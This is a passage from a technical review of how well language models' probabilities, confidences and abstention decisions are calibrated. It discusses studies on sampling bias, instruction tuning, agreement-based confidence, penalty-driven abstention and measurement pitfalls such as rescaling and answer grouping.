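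OLMo-2, an open model, has a publicly released copy from every stage of its training, so researchers can see which stages make its probabilities worse. The base model's average TV was 0.24. It rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. More training does not always raise TV. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of extra tokens of ordinary training but no instruction tuning, had a TV of 0.17, slightly better than its base model's 0.20.

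Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, reached the same conclusion without sampling. Ansari asked open-weight models for a random whole number from 1 to N and, for each number in that range, calculated the probability that the model writes it and then stops. If stopping were not required, the probability of 1 would include every reply that begins with 1, such as 17. Ansari then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1, so the TV leaves out invalid answers.

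When models picked numbers from 1 to 30, the total variation distance from uniform rose after instruction tuning in all 15 pairs of models. The median rose from 0.20 to 0.74, out of a maximum of 0.97.

| Model | TV, base | TV, instruction-tuned | Favourite number after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 14 |
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 17 |
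| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 15 |

The tuned version of gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 0.9996, so its distribution was almost as far from uniform as possible. But the most likely number differs between tuned models. Tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten pairs of base and tuned models and lowered it in five. In Qwen3-1.7B, 17 was the base model's most likely number, and tuning reduced its probability to almost zero.

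Ansari found more agreement on which numbers the models avoid. Tuned models almost never gave the endpoints, 1 and N, or multiples of ten when the range went up to 100. Base models gave the endpoints between 0.3 and 0.6 times as often as the average number between them, and gave multiples of ten 92% as often as they would if all numbers were equally likely. These habits partly resemble human ones. In surveys that Ansari cites, 28% of people asked for a digit chose 7, which was also the most common answer in 28 of Ansari's 33 tests of tuned models with numbers up to 10. Psychologists have suggested that people avoid endpoints because they don't look random.

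Part of the difference between the base and tuned models could come from their prompts, because the base models saw two worked examples and the tuned models saw a direct instruction. An experiment by Jang and colleagues makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. They kept the prompt fixed and varied how much of the change that tuning makes to a model's weights they added. As the fraction went from 0 to 1, the average TV rose from 0.20 to 0.46 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.24 to 0.32 for OLMo-2. Adding 1.25 times the change raised it to 0.52 and 0.41, respectively.

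Sampling settings explain very little of the concentration. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, but a common version of this rule added a median of only 0.035 to the total variation distance (TV) in Ansari's tests.

Ansari's results may not apply to models that reason before they answer. Ansari turned reasoning off because Qwen3 models normally begin with a marker that opens a block of reasoning, so a number has almost no probability of coming first. With reasoning on, the answer distribution would be an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might produce, and estimating it would require asking the same question many times.

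### Reporting the chances and drawing from them

A model that cannot draw answers at the stated rates may still be able to report those rates. On five tasks, gpt-4o's answers had an average TV of 0.52 from the stated distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, either as probabilities or as a list of example draws, the TV fell to 0.03. They also tried changing the request for a single draw by naming the model's bias, giving examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning, but the best result was 0.43. An explicit procedure for drawing an answer did not help much, because it needs a random number and the model had to supply that too.

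The prompt stated the distribution, so the model could reach 0.03 by doing little more than copying it. A set of 100 survey questions provides better evidence, because the prompt did not contain the distribution. When gpt-4o estimated how Americans had answered, its average TV from the real results was 0.22. When Jang and colleagues instead had it play 100 different respondents per question and counted the answers, the TV was 0.46.

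Smaller models may fail both at stating probabilities and at sampling from them. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on standard statistical distributions, such as the number of heads in a series of coin flips. For most families of distributions, the model could name the distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time. But when it had to list possible answers with their probabilities, the lists had a median total variation distance (TV) of 0.71 from the target. Its draws were also poor. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a 67.8% chance (TV 0.67).

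Arabi and colleagues report their results as excess TV, the measured TV minus the average TV a perfect sampler would get with the same number of draws. This corrects for the chance error described in the previous section. On 100 distributions from five families, the model's median excess TV was 0.589. Choosing the best temperature separately for each distribution, which requires knowing the right answer, lowered it only to 0.478. Larger untrained models did no better than the small one.

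They then trained the model to draw correctly. For each prompt, the model produces 64 answers. An answer x with a target probability q(x) gets the reward

2 × ( q(x) − share of the other 63 answers that equal x ).

An answer's reward is positive if it is rarer among the other 63 than it should be and negative if it is more common. Giving all 64 answers the same reward, based on how well the group matches the target, would not work because this kind of training only uses differences in reward within the group.

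About an hour of training on one graphics processor cut the excess TV by 79%, from 0.477 to 0.101, on most of the distributions in the training set. It fell by 36%, to 0.376, on the 100 distributions from families the model had not trained on. The model's scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following hardly changed. A simpler method, which trains directly on the target probabilities, fitted the training distributions better but lowered the model's scores by 10 points on the knowledge test and 23 on instruction following.

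In a separate experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on urn draws, which closely resemble the marble problems, and on survey answers with stated percentages. Its excess TV on new prompts of these kinds fell to about 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the best of four temperatures. Its score on the knowledge test fell by 2 points. Language models can therefore learn to draw at stated rates, at least for short lists of answers. All of this training used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so its effect on much larger models is unknown.

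For most applications, there is a simpler solution. If a model can report the chances accurately, ordinary software can make the draw.

### One system, three answer formats

Reported probabilities can also depend heavily on how the evaluator asks for them. Porcedda tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities instead of text, on the 365 true/false items described earlier (the Sys1Cal-v1 dataset). Jev can respond in three formats. "Noul" returns the probability that a proposition is true. "Choice" divides the probability between the options "False" and "True". "Score" divides it among ten levels, from completely false to completely true, which Porcedda converts to a single probability by taking the average level on a scale from 0 to 1.

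| System and format | Average TV from the ideal | Average TV between versions of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, Noul | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| Jev, Score | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Jev, Choice | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| SemIf, Choice | 0.371 | 0.117 |

SemIf is an open-source system that offers only the Choice format. The last column shows how much the answers changed between versions of the same problem. An ideal system would score zero in both columns.

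Noul and Choice require the same number for the same items, so the difference between 0.082 and 0.236 comes from the format. Porcedda ran every item ten times and averaged the probabilities before calculating the TV. Averaging can hide errors that cancel between runs.

On the marble problems, Jev in its Noul format had a TV of 0.08 and gpt-4o had a TV of 0.28. Jev was reporting a probability while gpt-4o was making a draw, and the items also differed in difficulty, so the gap doesn't mean that Jev is more than three times as accurate.

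### The hidden "uncertain" option

In the Choice format, Jev's errors follow a pattern. It gives "True" too much probability, especially when the proposition is more likely true than false. Porcedda suggests that Jev behaves as if it had three options, true, uncertain and false, and that the Choice format removes the uncertain one and rescales the other two to sum to 1:

Choice probability of "True" = T / (T + F).

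T, F and U are the hidden probabilities of true, false and uncertain. Porcedda takes T from the Score format and estimates U with a curve fitted to the data, U = T^0.53 × (1 − T)^1.01. If T is 0.40, U is 0.367, leaving 0.233 for F. The Choice format should then return T/(T + F) = 0.40/0.633 = 0.632. The same calculation in reverse corrects 0.632 to 0.400 in the earlier example of the automated decision.

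The correction lowers the average TV of the Choice answers from 0.236 to 0.120, and the median from 0.229 to 0.097. Porcedda's abstract reports a larger improvement, with the median overlap (1 minus TV) rising from 0.771 to 0.978, but those two figures use different measures. The 0.978 comes from replacing the single probability with a range from T to T + U, and counting the error as zero if the correct probability falls anywhere inside it. The ranges were 0.29 wide on average, and a range from 0 to 1 would get a perfect score on every item. Measured the same way as the 0.771, the median overlap after correction is 0.903.

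Porcedda fitted the curve and scored the correction on the same items, and describes no separate test set. The improvement is probably not just overfitting, because the curve has very few parameters and Porcedda fitted them to the relationship between Jev's Score and Choice answers, not to the correct probabilities. But Porcedda adopted the idea of a hidden option after seeing the pattern in these data, and the correction may not work on questions unlike these 92 artificial problems.

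The hidden option is much less certain than the pattern. If Jev set aside some probability as uncertain on an evenly balanced proposition, we would expect this to reduce true and false equally, leaving the Choice answer at 0.50. Porcedda's formula instead takes it all from false. With T at 0.50, it gives 0.34 to uncertain and 0.16 to false, so the Choice answer is 0.76. A bias towards the word "True", or towards the second option in the list, would produce a similar pattern. Porcedda accepts that the results do not prove Jev has a third truth value. Reversing the order of the options, or asking about the opposite proposition, would help distinguish these explanations.

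## How close do they come when only correctness can be checked?

Most questions have a right answer but don't state any probabilities, so an evaluator can check only whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The result depends heavily on how the evaluator measures confidence. Agreement among repeated answers is often close to calibrated, while the confidence models state is usually much too high. Even a model with well-calibrated confidence may not act on it.

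### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on whether agreement among sampled answers is calibrated. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition level). Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer).

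The models answered each question 50 times. For most of the maths questions, a simple program extracted the final answer from each reply. For the other questions, a second language model grouped the replies by meaning, as described earlier. The most common answer was then marked right or wrong, and its share of the replies was used as the model's confidence.

Fifty replies give a much better estimate of this share than ten. In an earlier example, taking only ten samples per question gave a calibrated model a false expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.11. With 50 samples it would be about 0.05. Nakkiran and colleagues scored the results with SmoothECE, which averages over nearby confidence levels instead of using bins. (It is not the same as the smooth calibration error described earlier.)

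Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all of the experiments. Whether they answered in a word or a sentence made little difference, and neither did their size. Some models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration error did not fall as accuracy rose. A weak model can be calibrated in this sense if its answers differ from one another often enough.

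### Why base models might be calibrated

This result needs explaining, because nobody trains base models to be calibrated about meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues argue, much as Kalai and colleagues did in the work described earlier, that if a model were miscalibrated, training would have left an easy way to lower its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that comes next.

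Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its largest answer class has a probability of 0.70. It could multiply the probability of every reply in that class by the same factor and rescale so that all the probabilities sum to 1:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^τ.

With τ = −0.44, the class falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and everything else rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The average loss on these questions falls by

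0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats,

which is the KL divergence from the actual outcomes to the old confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss, where τ can be different at each confidence level.

The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that training produces any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Whether this one is easy depends on what the model can predict about its own reply. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to adjust the probability of its first token, before any of the wording is fixed. To do this, it must already be able to estimate how likely its reply is to end in "Paris", but not whether Paris is correct.

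Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. They trained a small add-on to each model to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. Models whose add-ons predicted this distribution more accurately tended to be better calibrated. This is good support for the theory, though it comes from one family of models and one set of problems. The test can be run without knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it to predict whether a model will be calibrated on questions that have no answer key.

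The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a model may confidently repeat a popular mistake.

### Instruction tuning and chain of thought

The theory does not predict that models trained to earn a reward, rather than to predict text, will be calibrated. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2026 version that instruction tuning systematically breaks calibration, but one of their comparisons suggests that the type of tuning matters. They tested the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version trained further on preferences between pairs of answers. The version trained only to imitate examples was much better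 calibrated than the one trained on preferences. The theory predicts this result, because imitation uses the same log loss as ordinary training.

Chain of thought made base models underconfident on maths problems, although the same models were calibrated when they answered immediately. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at each problem, and its mistakes are scattered over many different wrong answers. The right answer is then always the most common one, so the model's most common answer has 100% accuracy but 60% confidence, a deviation of 0.40. The model can't easily correct this during training because it can't predict its answer until it has done the reasoning.

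Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder maths problems. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a reasoning model's calibration errors all have the same sign.

### Three sources of confidence on scientific questions

Müller and colleagues compared token, stated and sample-agreement confidence on scientific and mathematical questions. Their benchmark covers up to 20 models, but its 685,000 long replies come from 12 of them, all tuned for instructions or reasoning. Each model gave ten replies to each arithmetic problem. For each multiple-choice question, it judged each of the four options separately, ten times each, instead of choosing one letter. Average reply length ranged from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

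In the single-letter test described earlier, instruction tuning made the calibration of token probabilities worse in most model families, though not in Mistral's. Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral tended to settle on one option early in their reasoning and give its letter nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options, and their final probabilities stayed more spread out and better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but had no access to those methods.

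Token probabilities did no better on long replies. One method was to ask the model whether its own reply was true and read the probability of "true", which was close to 1 for many models whatever the reply. Another was to multiply the confidences of all the tokens, which drives the score of any long reply towards zero. Even if every token had a confidence of 0.99, a reply of 500 tokens would score 0.007.

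Only agreement among the ten replies followed accuracy well. Stated confidence was a poor guide, though the gpt-oss models' stated confidence did somewhat better on the hardest questions.

The result for agreement is more surprising than Müller and colleagues suggest. They present it as an extension of the finding about base models, but all 12 of their models had the kinds of training that often broke calibration in the earlier study. Part of the difference between the studies may come from how they summarised the results. They calculated the correlation between confidence and accuracy across the non-empty bins of each reliability diagram, weighting them equally. Correlation can miss poor calibration, since a model that is right 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the time at confidences of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% would have a perfect correlation of 1 and a deviation of 0.30 at every level. They also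 judged the diagrams to be well aligned, which is better evidence. The format probably matters too, since judging one option at a time leaves only two possible conclusions, so mistakes can't be spread over many wrong answers.

A more basic weakness of measuring confidence by agreement is that if a model makes the same mistake every time, all ten replies agree and its confidence is measured as 100%. More samples would not fix this, but Müller and colleagues found no sign that it happened often enough to spoil the results on their questions.

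### One reply or repeated replies

A model that varies its answers raises a question that most tests ignore: should its confidence describe the reply it has just given, or how often it gets the question right? Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call these response calibration and capability calibration. The target for capability calibration is the model's expected accuracy on a question x,

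μ(x) = probability that a newly sampled reply to x is correct,

and a confidence is perfectly calibrated in this sense if it equals μ(x) for every question.

Expected accuracy can differ from agreement. If seven of ten replies give one answer and two give another, agreement is 0.7 whichever answer is right, but expected accuracy is about 0.7 if the first is right and 0.2 if the second is. For the model that reasons its way to the right answer in 60% of attempts, a confidence of 0.60 matches its expected accuracy exactly but is far too low for its most common answer, which is right.

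Yang and colleagues calculate one Brier score against the correctness of a single reply and another against the expected accuracy. They prove that the two scores are related by

capability score = expected response score − average variance of correctness.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of its replies and has a confidence of 0.90. Each reply counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so the expected response score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Subtracting the variance of correctness, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, leaves a capability score of 0.04, which is (0.90 − 0.70)². If the confidence were 0.70, the capability score would be zero, but the response score would still be 0.21 because no single confidence can match both right and wrong replies.

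An evaluator has to estimate μ(x) by sampling. Yang and colleagues used 100 replies per question, which gives a standard error of at most 0.05. They tested three models on seven datasets. For the model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, they plotted the correctness of a single reply to each TriviaQA question against the model's expected accuracy on that question. Questions with a wrong reply had expected accuracies anywhere from 0 to 1, so one reply is weak evidence of how well the model can handle a question.

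The distinction matters most when a system can retry a question. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability μ, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. Consider two models that are both right 30% of the time and state 30% confidence on every question. The first has a 30% chance on each question, so five attempts succeed at least once on 83% of questions. The second always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest, so five attempts succeed on only 30%. An ordinary calibration test gives both models a perfect score, but the capability score is zero for the first and 0.21 for the second.

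However, this standard is demanding. For a model that always gives the same answer to a question, it mostly tests knowledge, like the per-question distance discussed earlier. Expected accuracy also changes with temperature, so a capability score applies only to the sampling settings used in the test.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways of predicting expected accuracy before the model answers. They concluded that a simple linear formula, trained on the model's internal activations after it reads the question, offered a good balance of accuracy and computation. The formula takes less computation than generating one token, while measuring agreement takes many full replies. Their minimum standard for a useful method was a confidence drawn at random between 0 and 1. That is easy to beat, because always stating 50% lowers the expected Brier score by 1/12 (about 0.083) without using any information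 about the question.

### Stated confidence in commercial models

Most users of commercial models see one reply and, if they ask, one stated confidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the average stated confidence of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi models with their accuracy on science questions. Almost all were overconfident, many severely, and greater capability did not solve the problem. Other tests show exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which stayed close to the diagonal in ConfidenceBench.

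Comparing averages gives good evidence of general overconfidence, but it can't show that a model is calibrated, because overconfidence at some levels can cancel underconfidence at others. Zhang and colleagues call their finding a scaling law of miscalibration, which suggests that miscalibration changes predictably with capability, but finding that nearly every model is overconfident doesn't establish such a trend.

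They trace part of the problem to a training method called on-policy distillation. In the version they study, the same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra information, such as a correct solution. The student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities without that information, so it learns a level of confidence that depends on having it.

To fix this, they change only the part of the training text that states a confidence. The student attempts each question several times, and they replace the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate, which estimates μ(x). The table shows the results on science questions for one form of distillation, with accuracy calculated from their figures for confidence and the gap.

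| Model | Training | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before distillation | 89.7% | 31.0% | +58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard distillation | 93.5% | 80.6% | +12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | With actual success rates | 77.0% | 80.3% | −3.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Before distillation | 83.1% | 33.8% | +49.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Standard distillation | 94.9% | 63.0% | +31.9 |
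| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | With actual success rates | 86.7% | 64.0% | +22.7 |

The remedy hardly changed accuracy and reduced the gap for both models, but Olmo remained clearly overconfident. In the table, standard distillation raised confidence, as Zhang and colleagues predicted, but it raised accuracy by more, so the gap shrank. The models were already badly overconfident before distillation, so copying an informed teacher can't be the only cause, though it may well keep confidence too high.

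### Calibrated confidence and bad decisions

All of these tests compare confidence with correctness. None of them checks whether the model uses its confidence when it decides what to do.

This example reuses the perfectly calibrated model from the discussion of abstention, whose confidence levels are in the table below. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0, so by the rule given earlier, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

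| Confidence level | Share of questions | Expected points for answering | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | −3.0 | −0.30 |
| 80% | 30% | −1.0 | −0.30 |
| 95% | 60% | +0.5 | +0.30 |

The model averages 0.30 points per question if it follows the rule and −0.30 if it answers everything, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Its ECE is zero in both cases because ECE depends on the confidences and results, not on whether the model chooses to answer. If it answers everything, its deviation from the ideal step is 0.40, since it should have abstained on 40% of the questions.

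A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence is useless for decisions, as in the earlier example where a model gives every answer 70%. Müller and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever nearly all of a model's confidences are close to its overall accuracy. No threshold can then separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

### Changing the penalty for errors

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would gain 1 point for a correct answer and lose a stated number of points, up to 100, for a wrong one. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The researchers tested the models on GSM8K, a hard subset of GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult set of expert questions.

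The models hardly changed their behaviour and kept answering almost everything, even questions where they were usually wrong and the penalty was extreme. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, as it shouldn't, since the penalty for an error doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

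Wang and colleagues report how often a model's decisions matched the ideal ones for its own stated confidence. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the deviation from the ideal step. The next table shows six of their ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of at least 10. The points are rescaled for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstains scores zero.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Deviation from ideal step | Points, own decisions | Points, ideal rule |
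|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.74 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.82 | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.51 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The last column shows what would have happened if software had applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. All ten models would have done better, often much better, but still worse than a program that always abstains, because their stated confidence was too high on the answers that passed the threshold. On questions this hard, the models were badly miscalibrated, and their decisions to answer or abstain also didn't follow their stated confidence.

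ECE poorly predicted how well the rule would work. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-nano had almost the same ECE, yet the rule left Gemini 3 Flash with a substantial loss and GPT-5-nano with almost none. GPT-5-nano was also overconfident, but probably mostly at confidence levels well below the threshold, where the rule makes it abstain. For a decision with a high threshold, the deviation curve above that threshold matters far more than the average over all levels.

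The deviation from the ideal step needs similar care, because it counts a wrong decision just short of the threshold the same as one far from it. Wang and colleagues also measured the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold whenever the decision was wrong. Dividing their average by the share of wrong decisions gives the average distance per wrong decision, which is about 0.07 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.46 for GPT-5-nano. When GPT-4.1-mini decided wrongly, it had typically answered with a stated confidence just short of the threshold, while GPT-5-nano often answered at about 50% confidence when it should have been at least 91% sure.

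This also helps explain why the match between decisions and confidence was good at penalties up to 5 and collapsed from 10 upwards. The threshold for answering is 83% at a penalty of 5 and 91% at 10, so a model that always answers and states 88% confidence would go from perfectly consistent to perfectly inconsistent without changing its behaviour. Wang and colleagues instead describe the models as becoming unstable at high penalties.

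The same insensitivity appears in models that process images and video. Berman and Deng (2026), in *Good Memory Has ECC*, showed nine families of such models a long stream of text or video and asked whether a short sequence or event had occurred in it. One set of payoffs gave 3 points for a right answer and took away 1 for a wrong one, which sets the threshold at 25%. The other gave 1 point and took away 4, which sets it at 80%.

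On the artificial streams, about half the correct answers were "yes". A model that has forgotten everything still has about a 50% chance of guessing right, so it should never abstain at a threshold of 25%. At 80%, it should abstain on everything it can't remember well, because a blind guess loses 1.5 points on average. Most models answered about as often under both sets of payoffs, and many abstained more when the penalty for errors was smaller. Berman and Deng did find that models had some ability to choose which questions to skip, since the ones they skipped at the higher threshold were generally ones they had got wrong at the lower one. Most models also scored slightly better when the prompt gave the correct payoffs, though many still scored below zero.

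### Stating the threshold

Models respond more clearly when the prompt gives the threshold itself. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option SimpleQA questions without the option to abstain. It got 63.7% right. Its token probabilities were far too extreme, but after temperature scaling on a separate set of questions, the ECE was only 0.046.

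They then gave GPT-4o the option to abstain. The prompt said it was better to be safe and falsely suggested that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. On the fitted curve, its chance of abstaining was 50% at about 77% confidence and fell only gradually as confidence rose, to 27% at 97% confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%, a small gain given that it skipped more than half. The prompt stated no payoffs, so, as with Gemma's natural threshold, there is no ideal threshold to compare the 77% with.

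A further experiment removed that ambiguity by telling GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. The threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percentage points. Ideally, T₅₀ would equal the confidence. At 80% confidence it was only 46%, so GPT-4o was much too cautious. The next table uses the fitted curve to compare its behaviour at 80% confidence with the ideal step.

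| Stated threshold | Ideal chance of abstaining | GPT-4o's chance of abstaining | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 18% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0% | 53% | 0.53 |
| 70% | 0% | 68% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

GPT-4o's chance of abstaining rises steadily with the threshold, so it follows the instruction to some extent. But between thresholds of 70% and 90%, where the model should switch from always answering to always abstaining, that chance rises by only 12 points. A low ECE for the rescaled token probabilities doesn't produce good decisions by itself. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o, because the researchers calculated the rescaled confidence afterwards and the model had no direct access to it.

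Three other models also abstained more at lower confidence, but they gave confidence different weights. The multiplier in the formula, ideally 1, was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B.

An intervention on Gemma provides the strongest evidence that the model's confidence affects whether it abstains. The researchers took the difference between Gemma's average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model worked on new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from confidence shifting between the real answers and the abstention option, and about a quarter came from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

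These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found almost no response to penalties. Models may respond more to a stated threshold because they don't have to calculate it. A penalty of 9 affects the decision only if the model works out that it should be 90% sure, while an instruction to abstain below 90% requires only a comparison. The choice of models and prompts may matter as much. The abstention study left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions when given the option. Gemma almost never abstained under the original threshold instruction until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best at a threshold of 100%. Testing the same models on the same questions, with the penalty in one prompt and the equivalent threshold in another, would help separate these explanations.

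It is safer for a developer to collect the confidence separately and let ordinary software apply the threshold. This removes the model's inconsistent decisions, but the HLE results show that the model still loses points if its confidence is too high in the range above the threshold. Agreement among samples is a better candidate for that confidence than a stated number, provided the developer can pay for the extra replies and has checked how accurate the answers above the threshold are on similar questions.

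## What must be assumed before a score can be interpreted?

A calibration score can mislead even if the evaluator has plenty of data and a suitable distance measure, because it also depends on how the evaluator groups the replies, words the prompts, converts confidence phrases into numbers, marks the answers and chooses the questions. A model can also have a low score even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

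### Probability outside the allowed answers

Evaluators often rescale the probabilities of the allowed answers so that they sum to 1. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) asked models whether people in a US survey earned more than $50,000 a year. The paper took the probabilities of the two option letters and used P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) as the model's probability of A. This formula gives 0.67 for a model that puts 0.60 on A and 0.30 on B, but also for one that puts 0.006 on A and 0.003 on B.

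Rescaling can hide a failure when the valid mass is low. The base version of Mistral-7B-v0.1 had an average valid mass of only 0.30 on the marble problems of Lovering and colleagues. Suppose a model like this completes the sentence about a bag of 51 purple and 98 white marbles, and gives "purple" a probability of 0.10 and "white" 0.20. After rescaling, its total variation distance (TV) from the ideal is 0.009, which looks almost perfect. The true distance depends on how the other 0.70 should be counted.

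| The other 0.70 | Purple | White | TV from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out by rescaling | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.009 |
| Other wordings of "purple" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Other wordings of "white" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Neither colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Lovering and colleagues consider a valid mass of 0.30 too low to interpret and start to trust the proportions above about 0.75. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) set a stricter limit in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*. They had seven models, including GPT-5.4, choose how much to take from or give to a shared pool, but could see the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens at each step. If the valid answers among those tokens had a total probability below 0.90, the researchers flagged the result, left it out of any analysis that needed the full distribution, and never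 filled in the missing probability.

Filling in missing probabilities is risky. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reads the 20 most likely tokens and gives each missing survey option a capped share of the leftover probability. If no option has a usable probability, it substitutes a uniform distribution. A failed measurement then looks the same as a result from a model that assigns every option equal probability, and it scores very well on any question where people's answers are evenly split.

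Listing the options in the prompt, as Kadavath and colleagues did, is a simple way to raise the valid mass. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that adding even one worked example also helps. An evaluator should still report the valid mass at each confidence level, along with the score before and after rescaling. If the two scores are far apart, the evaluator should also explain which other outputs received the rest of the probability.

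### Replies in the wrong answer class

When an evaluator measures confidence by agreement among samples, a mistake in grouping the answers changes the measured confidence. Suppose seven of ten replies mean Paris, but the evaluator puts the four full sentences in one group and the three one-word replies in another. The measured confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.4. If the model is right on 70% of such questions, it will look underconfident by 0.30 even though it is perfectly calibrated. Grouping different answers together raises the measured confidence instead, which makes the model look more confident than it is.

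The standard grouping tools make both mistakes. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested them on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another, gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", so they will tend to split classes. Sentence encoders, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers and compare the lists, gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other, so they will tend to merge classes.

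A language model judge seems to work better on short factual answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which the judge was about 94% accurate and most of its errors were failures to group long-winded refusals together.

The way answers are grouped can greatly affect calibration even when it barely changes AUROC. *Anchor and Check* (2026) switched from exact text matching to an entailment model on two sets of factual questions, which lowered the AUROC of agreement-based methods by only 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. But AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it depends only on how the confidences rank. A grouping rule that halved every confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration.

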